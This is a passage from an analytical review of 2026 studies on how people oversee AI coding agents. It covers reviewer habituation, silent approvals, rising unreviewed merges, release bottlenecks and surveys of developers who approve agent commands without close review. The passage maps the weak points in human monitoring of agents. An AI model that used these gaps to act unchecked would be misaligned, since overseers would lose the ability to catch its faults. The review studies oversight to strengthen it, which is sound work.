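Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation, mainly because of how reviewers' commenting changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more (correlation −0.56). Those whose approval rate rose by over 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those with a stable rate left about as many. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had simply come to trust the agents, they would have approved more but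 inspected the code just as deeply.

This argument isn't very convincing, because even a careful reviewer will find less to object to in better code. Approvals also tend to come with fewer comments than other reviews, so a rise in approvals can by itself lower the average number of comments. Suppose approvals average 0.3 inline comments and other reviews average 1.3. Raising the approval rate from 27.9% to 42.4% would then lower the overall average from 1.02 comments to 0.88. That is about two thirds of the drop that Yu and colleagues found, and it would occur even if reviewers treated the code they would have approved anyway just as before.

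Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found no further support for habituation in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up analysis of 10,104 inline comments by the same reviewers. They expected comments to become vaguer and more repetitive with experience. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments named specific pieces of code, and how often comments asked for something or proposed a change. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments, none of the four measures showed a steady decline, and the comments stayed about as long as before.

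The follow-up did find that individuals' comments changed over time, using a model that turns each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each reviewer's later comments differed from her earlier ones by more than they would if her comments were shuffled at random, but different reviewers changed in different directions. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often comments named specific code, which counts against the idea that less specific comments could give early warning of careless approval. The follow-up uses the same data as the first paper, so it isn't independent confirmation of the rise in approval.

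The evidence on workload is mixed. Waiting times more than tripled, which fits a growing backlog, but they had almost no relationship with approval (correlation 0.08, which could easily be chance). Pressure can also make reviewers reject more contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 294 repositories in which contribution pressure grew while the merge rate for one-time contributors fell about 18% below its expected level. An overloaded maintainer might approve changes from a familiar agent with little checking and reject changes from strangers, but the AIDev records can't show whether that happened.

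Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges became rarer, which they describe as the opposite of the decline in oversight that Yu and colleagues report. Both findings could be true, because the first is about whether anyone reviews a change at all and the second is about what a person does after reviewing many. A project that began requiring a review of every agent pull request could end up with more reviews, each less careful.

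The rise in approval among these 400 reviewers is fairly well established. Habituation is a plausible explanation, particularly since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But better agents and better-chosen tasks could produce a similar rise.

### When a review pays for itself

Less checking can be a sensible response to better code. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. The time that a review can be expected to save is

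value = p × c × L

where p is the chance that the change contains a fault, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a fault that is there, and L is the cost of a fault that gets through, in hours. Suppose the reviewer has a 40% chance of catching a fault, and each missed fault costs 10 hours.

| Fault rate | Calculation | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.4 × 10 | 0.4 hours (24 minutes) |
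| 2% | 0.02 × 0.4 × 10 | 0.08 hours (about 5 minutes) |

If a review takes 15 minutes, it is worth doing only when the fault rate is above about 6%, for example at 10% but not at 2%. Once the agent's fault rate falls below 6%, a reviewer who stops reading closely saves time overall, even though more of the remaining faults get through.

The result depends heavily on how much time a fault would waste. If the change handles payments and a fault would waste 500 hours, a review is worth four hours even at a 2% fault rate. Reviewers who check less because their trust is justified should therefore do so mostly where a mistake would waste little time. If they cut their checking equally for a spelling correction and a change to the payment system, habituation or workload would be a better explanation than justified trust. The formula leaves out other benefits of review, such as a second person learning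 how the code works.

In practice, the reviewer doesn't know the fault rate. She sees only the faults she catches, at a rate of p × c, which falls when the agent improves or her attention slips. The next table applies this to 1,000 pull requests, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Fault rate | Chance of catching | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
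| Better agent, same attention | 2.5% | 40% | 10 | 15 |
| Same agent, less attention | 10% | 10% | 10 | 90 |

In both of the later cases, the reviewer finds 10 faults where she used to find 40. If habituation has made her less attentive, she may take the drop as proof that the agent has improved and deserves her trust, and check even less. Her approvals and comments would look much the same in either case, so more data like AIDev's is unlikely to settle the dispute.

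### Data that would separate the explanations

Data on the faults that reviewers missed would help most. The last two rows of the table show the same number of faults caught, but 15 missed in one and 90 in the other. Researchers could trace later bug fixes and reverts to the pull requests that introduced the faults, and calculate what share of the known faults each reviewer had caught, early and late in her experience with agents. A steady share with fewer faults overall would point to justified trust, and a falling share to habituation or workload. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues say the cleanest test is the rate of faults found after merging, but AIDev doesn't include it.

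A merge can't replace that data. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. Tracing faults also has limits, because some silent defects are never found and others take months to appear. A reviewer's recent record will therefore look better than it is unless researchers give early and late changes the same length of time for faults to appear.

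To separate workload from habituation, researchers would need to know how many changes each reviewer had waiting and how long she actively spent on each one. If workload is the cause, she should catch fewer faults on busy days and more when the queue shrinks. With habituation, she should instead catch fewer after a long run of harmless changes, even with an empty queue, and perhaps improve for a while after finding a fault or taking a break. Public records don't include active reading time, though some companies log it.

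A project could measure checking more directly by planting faults of similar difficulty in its review queue, with safeguards to stop them from being released. If reviewers then caught a smaller share of these faults, their checking would have become less effective, even if the agent's other code had improved. Assigning changes at random would stop reviewers from choosing the ones they already trusted. If the project varied the length of the queue and the number of harmless changes before each planted fault, it could estimate the effects of workload and habituation separately.

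## Company records and the path from code to release

Companies can usually see how much work each reviewer has and which developers used AI. Public projects often don't show who used AI, and they rarely show reviewers' workloads. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used one software company's records to study 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

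### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The target was twice as many merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company, which the researchers don't name, didn't limit its developers' use of AI coding tools. The developers used Cursor at first and later mostly Claude Code. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

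The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces.

Output hardly changed when the officer announced the target but rose when individual developers started using AI, so the tools probably caused much of the increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling follows a company-wide trend that they can't attribute to AI with their method.

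### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The review load, or pull requests per reviewer, therefore roughly doubled:

3.1 / 1.5 ≈ 2.1

Total pull requests grew 3.1 times and pull requests per developer grew 2.09 times, so the number of active developers grew about 1.5 times. The number of reviewers had grown as fast as the number of authors, and each reviewer's load doubled because each author produced twice as much. Hiring more developers who worked the same way would not have reduced that load, since each would also have added about 44 pull requests a month to the queue.

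The amount of code to review probably grew a little more than the number of pull requests. Changed lines per developer rose from about 5,200 a month to 12,500, even after the researchers capped the largest pull requests. If the numbers of authors and reviewers grew at the same rate, each reviewer had about 2.4 times as many lines to read.

He and colleagues divided human reviews into those with a written comment and silent approvals, which had none. The table applies their approximate percentages to an invented company that starts with 1,000 pull requests and 100 reviewers and then grows at the same rates.

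| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 390 (39%) | 650 (21%) |
| Silently approved by a person | 500 (50%) | 1,460 (47%) |
| No human review | 110 (11%) | 990 (32%) |
| Commented reviews per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approvals per reviewer | 5.0 | 9.7 |

In this example, each reviewer comments on about as many pull requests as before but silently approves nearly twice as many. In the company's records, the median reviewer likewise commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Silent approvals stayed near half of all pull requests because the total was growing so quickly. The number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

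The steady number of commented reviews suggests that reviewers could do only a limited number of thorough reviews and approved the rest more quickly. But as with the public reviewers whose approval rates rose, the records don't show how much of the change came from workload, habituation or justified trust.

The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, so AI tools examined many of the changes that no person reviewed.

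### Comparing one author's changes within one month

He and colleagues also asked whether AI-written pull requests took longer to review than others. Simply comparing averages could easily give the wrong answer, because some authors' work goes through review faster than others' whether or not they use AI.

Suppose Ruth's pull requests take 20 hours to review when she writes them without AI and 24 when she uses it. Owen works on a simpler part of the website, and his take five hours without AI and six with it. For both of them, AI-written changes take 20% longer to review. Ruth uses AI for one of her ten pull requests, and Owen uses it for nine of his ten. The AI-written changes then average 7.8 hours and the others 18.5, so AI appears to cut review time by more than half.

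The researchers avoided this by comparing each author's AI-written pull requests with the same author's other pull requests from the same month. Their equation was

log y = author + month + β·AI + ζ₁·log(1 + lines) + ζ₂·log(1 + files) + ε

where y is an outcome such as review time, and AI is 1 if the pull request has the company's AI label and 0 if it doesn't. The author term accounts for lasting differences between people, such as Ruth's harder projects. The month term accounts for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or a long queue. The terms for lines and files account for size, ε covers everything else, and β is the difference that remains.

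After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than other pull requests to go from first human review to merge or closure (β = 0.181, e^0.181 ≈ 1.20). They also waited about 15% longer for the first human review and received about 9% more human comments. They were about as likely as other pull requests to get a human review, and went through about as many rounds of changes.

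Reviewers commented on a smaller share of all pull requests in 2026 than they had earlier, but within any one month they wrote slightly more about the AI-written ones than about the others. Like Bodkin and colleagues' weighted figures for public repositories, these figures show little sign that people singled out AI-written code for less review.

The longer reviews are weak evidence of closer reading, because the measure includes waiting time. Developers also chose when to use AI. If Ruth gave the agent her more complicated tasks, those pull requests could take longer to review even with the same number of lines and files. The equation can compare Ruth's pull requests with each other, but it can't show how long the same task would have taken to review if she had written the code by hand.

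### A faster queue with fewer people in it

The company's 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaked at nearly 66 hours, and then fell in early 2026. That drop alone is not enough to conclude that reviewers had caught up.

Pull requests with a commented human review hadn't fully recovered, however. Their 90% mark rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests went through that slower process. The share of merged pull requests with a commented human review fell from a high of 48% before the target to about 21% by the end. Late in the study, the company also started sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

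If the company sent routine changes through the automatic route and had people review riskier ones, it may have used their limited attention sensibly and lost little useful checking. He and colleagues don't show how well it separated the two. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer examine.

### Faults that reverts detect and miss

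Reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. One would expect that share to rise if the company had let many more serious faults through. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests per developer grew about 1.8 times.

This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If a third of changes were going in without human review and often breaking the product, developers would probably have undone more of them. Perhaps human review of those changes would rarely have caught such faults, or AI reviewers caught enough of them instead. In either case, the company lost less protection than the fall in human review suggests.

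But even if the revert rate stays constant, more code means more faults for users. If developers revert 2% of changes, they revert 20 out of 1,000 and 62 out of 3,100.

A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and remove that change instead of repairing it. In the library example, if Ruth discovers the third renewal a month later, she will probably correct the one faulty line and keep the rest of the feature. If no member ever tries a third renewal, she may never discover the fault.

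Agents can speed up repairs, which may reduce reverts even if faults don't become less common. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, faster than pull requests overall, but they couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Part of the growth may also come from wording, because they identified bug fixes mainly by titles and branch names, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do.

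The researchers tried to find repairs that a count of reverts would miss. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another change was merged. But the author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes may only mean that the author was busy. The test doesn't count repairs by colleagues or check whether the fix touched the same code. Since 45.5% of the pull requests had a follow-up fix within a week, a modest number of extra repairs would be hard to detect.

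Slow decay in maintainability is even harder to see in reverts. Suppose Ruth's agent writes the 14-day renewal period into five separate files. The website works, so Ruth has no reason to revert the change. A year later, the library changes the period to 21 days, and Ruth updates only four of the files. She then has to fix a fault caused by the agent's original change, which was never reverted.

Evidence on whether AI causes this kind of decay is mixed. He and colleagues cite their earlier study of open-source projects, in which adopting Cursor increased code complexity over the long term. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended AI-assisted code had no more difficulty than those who extended other code. The company's revert rate can't resolve this, because such faults may appear long after the study ended and may not lead to a revert.

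### Delivery speed and instability

Another measure of quality is delivery instability, roughly how often changes that reach users cause failures and need repair. It can include faults that developers fix without reverting the change. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from Google's research program on software delivery, found that AI adoption was associated with both faster delivery and more instability. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, notes that AI adoption had been associated with slower delivery a year earlier, but that its relationship with instability hadn't improved since.

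DORA's estimates rely on people's reports about themselves and their teams, and compare people who use AI more with otherwise similar people who use it less. A developer may remember a dramatic failure better than a month without one, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in other ways. The estimates are therefore weaker evidence of AI's effects than a comparison of the same developers before and after they start using it. But they cover many organisations, while He and colleagues studied one with unusually favorable conditions for AI.

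Both findings can be right. He and colleagues had no data on incidents, so the company could have had more failures without more reverts. Its developers may also have had better tests or more experience with AI than DORA's respondents.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI, gives more alarming figures, with incidents per pull request up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. If both figures described the same typical team, its monthly pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.6 / 3.42 ≈ 0.47), yet the post also says that teams completed more coding tasks. The figures may be averages over different teams, so it would be a mistake to multiply a particular company's incident count by 3.4.

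The post also reports that, in DORA's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. If the team's output also grew from 100 changes a month to 200, its failures would rise from five a month to 12.

### From 180% more commits to 30% more releases

If people can't keep up with what agents produce, some of the extra code should fail to reach users. Records from CircleCI, a company that sells automated software building and testing, give some support for this. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) describes more than 28 million runs of CircleCI customers' automated workflows. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams.

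In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much the gains shrink at each stage. They combined Microsoft's usage records with public GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers and counted lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A commit is a small set of changes that a developer saves with a short description, and a release is a numbered version of the software that a project makes available.

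The researchers used a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event with similar people who didn't experience it. For each developer who adopted an AI tool, they found another who had been about as active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Matching on activity matters because people often start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. Looking a year back avoids comparing AI users with people who may have been using AI privately.

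Suppose Ruth averaged four commits a week before adopting an agent and nine a week about six months later, a rise of 125%. Her match, Owen, went from four commits a week to five over the same months of the previous year, a rise of 25%. The estimated effect of the agent would be the difference, 100 percentage points.

Demirer and colleagues tested this method on two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, was associated with a 23% rise. Busy periods therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the much larger effects for AI.

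The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with separate effects for autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
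| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding across the rows gives the study's main figures, a rise of about 180% in commits and about 30% in releases. The commit total includes agents working alone, but the release total doesn't. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%, still far more than releases.

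The percentages are also averages of each developer's own change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 150. Among supervised-agent users, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. The estimates for releases include only people who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, so they leave out most of the developers.

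Counting releases may understate how much software reached users. For example, a project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule after its developers adopt agents, but put twice as many features in each version.

### How a fixed human input limits the total

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity is high for flour from two mills, because a baker can use either, and close to zero for bicycle frames and wheels, because a factory with 100 frames can build only 100 bicycles no matter how many wheels it has.

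They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means AI output and human effort are closer to complements than to substitutes. At that value, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a producer would raise the ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

The following illustration gives the two inputs equal weight:

total = (0.5·A⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

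Here A is AI output and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI output doubles, the expression in brackets becomes 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and the total is about 1.21.

| AI output | Human effort | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.2 | 1.51 |

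Doubling AI output raises the total by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. Beyond that, the total can grow only if people do more or the work requires less human effort. With unlimited AI output, 20% more human effort raises the total by 20%.

The equal weights are only for illustration. The study's best fit gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25. With those weights, doubling the previous stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 43%, and increasing it without limit raises the next stage's output by about 59%. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, and the gain shrinks at each one.

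Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the formula gives gains of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). The match is close, but the researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit these five measured gains.

The estimate of 0.25 comes entirely from autocomplete in 2022, so it may not describe current agents. When Demirer and colleagues applied it to supervised agents, the formula predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they had measured. They attribute the difference to agents also helping with these later stages, which autocomplete left to people. The model also holds human effort fixed at each stage, but a developer who spends less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. Either change would increase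 the share of the coding gain that reaches release, so 26% isn't a limit on what AI can add to software development.

### Bottlenecks before and after review

The gap between commits and releases could come from delays at any step that depends on people, not only from a shortage of reviewers. Besides reviewing code, people have to decide what to build, make the new code fit with what is already there, test the result, and choose when to release it.

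With supervised agents, the gain falls from 741% in lines of code to 65% in pull requests opened and 20% in releases, so most of the drop comes before a colleague would normally review the code. Developers do their own checking in that earlier stage, and some of the code may disappear because they reject or rewrite it. But agents also tend to write longer code for the same task, which raises the number of lines without adding features. The drop from 65% to 20% includes the effect of review by colleagues and of everything else that happens before a release.

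Another bottleneck may come after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly stable between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may not have found the good ones, which more code review wouldn't fix.

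Even when AI writes most of a company's code, a person may still have to check the changes. As The Decoder reports in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google says that AI generates three quarters of its new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that its developers then review it. These shares don't measure how closely the developers read the code or how long it waited for review.

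## Surveys of what developers say they check

Company records can show that someone approved a change without commenting, but not whether they read it first. Researchers can learn more by asking developers, who can't report the faults they missed but can describe which parts of an agent's work they try to check and which they let through. Several groups surveyed developers in 2026 and got widely different percentages, partly because they asked different questions.

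### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked each person about both reviewing the agent's code and approving its actions, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

About 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Respondents also reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, and 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type of action.

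Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. Each group had only about 100 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but the true gap could also be much larger. By a rough calculation, careful reviewers could be anywhere from 19 percentage points less likely to seven points more likely than the others to approve actions this way.

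Someone could plausibly have one habit without the other. In the library example, Ruth can read the diff of the renewal feature when she has time and go back to it later. When the agent asks to run a command on the database, she is often busy with something else and has to predict what the command will do.

The 61% may sound worse than it is, because it includes developers who study six types of request closely and quickly approve only the seventh, along with those who quickly approve everything. Quick approval is also reasonable for familiar or harmless actions, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask about standing permissions, and a developer who has already allowed most commands may have few prompts left to answer.

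Still, many of these people seem to have approved several types of action loosely. If 21% of respondents had been lax about each of the seven types, and their answers had been unrelated, about 81% (1 − 0.79⁷) would have been lax about at least one. Only 64% were, even though most types had rates above 21%, so the lax answers came from a smaller group of people.

It is also unclear how well the word "carefully" measures what respondents do. Respondents who said they inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The general description of being careful was not related to closer approval. Similarly, in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves as generally thorough didn't spend more time checking. The weak link between code review and action approval may partly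 come from the vagueness of "carefully" in the question. The evidence from specific practices is also limited, because only six of the 76 combinations that Wu and colleagues tested showed a clear relationship, and one of those was in the opposite direction.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the request. In the survey, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 64% said they often approved some type of action without looking closely, so at least 27% must have done both. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, which would have let them review those actions later.

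### More autonomy without closer approval

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy made up for it by reviewing the remaining requests more closely. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, such as planning and testing, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, people who gave the agent more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43. Autonomy had no detectable relationship with the use of safeguards.

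The type of work explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%. The rest may come from developers differing in which activities they give more autonomy, or from noise in the ratings. Many tools set permissions for a whole session or project, which may encourage people to use one level of autonomy for everything.

Some developers may compensate for loose approval by watching the agent. In the survey, 57% said they monitored its output and stepped in when needed. In Anthropic's usage records, experienced users turn on auto-approval more often and also interrupt more often. But Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the developers who approve loosely are the ones who monitor the agent closely. About 65% of respondents said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction,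 compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky command.

Respondents who knew of past problems with agents didn't review agents' actions more closely either. Almost three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. The odds ratio was about 3, and still 2.8 after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited.

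This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The survey was done at one point in time, so lax approval may have caused some of the incidents that respondents knew about. People who tend to tick many boxes would also look well informed and lax. The comparison group had only 46 people. But if awareness made developers much more careful, the difference would probably go the other way. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than others did.

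### Too much code to read line by line

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Since 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, at least 21% must have given both answers. They may review carefully now but doubt they can keep it up, or they may count a review as careful without reading each line.

Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents tended to agree with this more if they found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or felt more pressure to keep up with others. The correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.21), but they suggest that developers leave some code unchecked because they lack time or attention, not because they trust the agent.

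About 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated that way was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, at 59%. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make respondents give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted more reliable agents. More than half wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it.

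### From 583 submissions to 203

Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6. The researchers screened the responses heavily because payment and an open link attract people who click through without reading, and because AI can now fill in a survey convincingly.

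The survey received 583 submissions, of which 122 were excluded for reasons such as incomplete answers, failed attention checks, duplication, and, in five cases, respondents identifying themselves as bots or language models. Of the remaining 461, 379 had come through social media and referrals.

The completion times of those 379 responses fell into two groups, one fast and one slow. The researchers fitted a statistical curve to each group and found the time at which a response was equally likely to belong to either, about 13 minutes. They removed the 251 responses completed faster than that. They then examined 38 suspicious cases by hand and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

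If they had stopped after the first step, more than half of their sample would have been responses they later judged too fast to trust. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this. The 13-minute limit probably also removed some honest fast readers. If busy developers both finish surveys faster and approve commands more quickly, the remaining sample would make developers look more careful than they are. It is somewhat reassuring that all the Prolific responses passed the limit and that the main results in that group were in the same direction.

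Even with perfect screening, this kind of sample can't give a reliable percentage for all developers. About 64% of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, and a third answered as freelance or independent developers. The survey is better evidence that one person can review carefully but approve actions loosely than that exactly 61% of careful reviewers do so.

### Reviewers at one large company

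A much larger survey covers people who review their colleagues' changes, like Owen in the library example. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large, unnamed multinational software company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. They emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on the company's code-hosting platform. About 9% responded, giving 2,590 usable responses between 29 July and 21 August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

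Among respondents who could compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with the amount and pace of review had become harder, 22% said it had become easier, and the rest reported no change. The table shows how often reviewers ran into particular problems, and whether this happened more or less often than before.

| Problem | At least half the time | More than before | Less than before |
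|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Someone merged a change they had wanted to review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

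More respondents said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common, probably because AI writes descriptions readily. Respondents also saw the same mistakes repeated across pull requests less often, and were evenly split on whether changes more often lacked evidence of testing. Because they didn't say every problem was growing, their reports of those that were, such as oversized changes, are more believable.

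The question about thoroughness is especially useful because it asks reviewers to compare a review with their own standard. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, ratings of thoroughness were informative for that kind of comparison. If reviewers at this company can judge themselves equally well, the 35% who often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted probably missed things they would otherwise have looked for.

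About 71% of reviewers also said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters, such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort making sure that a change solved the right problem. This shift could be a good use of their time if tests and AI tools catch the smaller faults, but it offers little protection against a silent defect like Ruth's third renewal, where the design is right and one comparison is wrong. Review also drained 56% of them more than before, by their own account, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

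Most comparisons with the past come from only about 240 to 320 people each, because the researchers split the questions among respondents to keep the survey short. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI. The sample may look more diligent than the company as a whole, since the researchers invited only people who had recently posted a comment, which excluded anyone who approved every change silently. On the other hand, reviewers with too much work may have been keener to answer a survey about it. Still, the main finding fits records that He and colleagues collected at another company, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

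### What "always check" means

The most widely repeated figure on checking comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar sells tools that automatically check code for faults. In October 2025 it surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers and had used AI at work in the past year. Only a quarter said their team or company regularly used agents, so the answers are mostly about AI-written code in general.

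Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". About 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. Sonar summarised this by saying that only 48% of developers always check their code. The news site ITPro went further, claiming in the headline of *So much for 'trust but verify'* that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code".

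That headline is wrong. Nearly half of the respondents chose the strongest answer, that they always check, and only one in seven disagreed. Those who somewhat agreed probably check most of the time. Sonar also didn't ask respondents whether they skipped checks because AI code takes longer to review than colleagues' code, which is the reason the headline gives. The 38% it cites for this comes from a separate question comparing the effort of the two kinds of review, and 27% said AI code took less effort.

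Sonar's statement also covers only checks made before committing, and a commit can be little more than a saved copy of unfinished work. Ruth might commit the agent's changes every few minutes in case something goes wrong, then read the whole diff before she opens a pull request. She would truthfully disagree with the statement even though she reads every line before Owen sees it.

Researchers have asked about similar habits in several ways, with very different results.

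| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early-2025 trial | Reading every line of the AI code they used | 75% (12 of 16) |
| Sonar, October 2025 | Always checking before committing, "completely agree" | 48% |
| Sonar, October 2025 | The same statement, "completely" or "somewhat agree" | 75% |
| Wu and colleagues, August–September 2026 | Carefully reviewing most or all agent code | 52% |

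These numbers are not good evidence of a trend. Sonar's result rises from 48% to 75% if it includes respondents who somewhat agree, and no two surveys in the table differ by more than those 27 points. The wording of the questions also matters, because running the tests could count as a "check" but not as having "read every line." The developers in METR's trial maintained large projects with strict standards, while Wu and colleagues' respondents were all agent users, many of them freelancers.

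People may also give the answer that makes them look responsible, which researchers call social desirability bias. Suppose 40% of developers carefully review most of the code, and 20% of the rest claim they do. Then 52% would report careful review (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20). Nobody knows how large this effect is here. Anonymity probably helps, since half of Wu and colleagues' respondents admitted approving code they didn't fully understand. But developers can also be honestly mistaken, because they may remember the change they studied for an hour better than the ten they skimmed.

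Developers' answers also cover different amounts of agent-written code. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the last month was fully generated by agents. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* reports an average of about 47%. This figure is approximate, because respondents chose from broad ranges and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers to match the world's developers, which makes its sample more representative than those of most of the other surveys.

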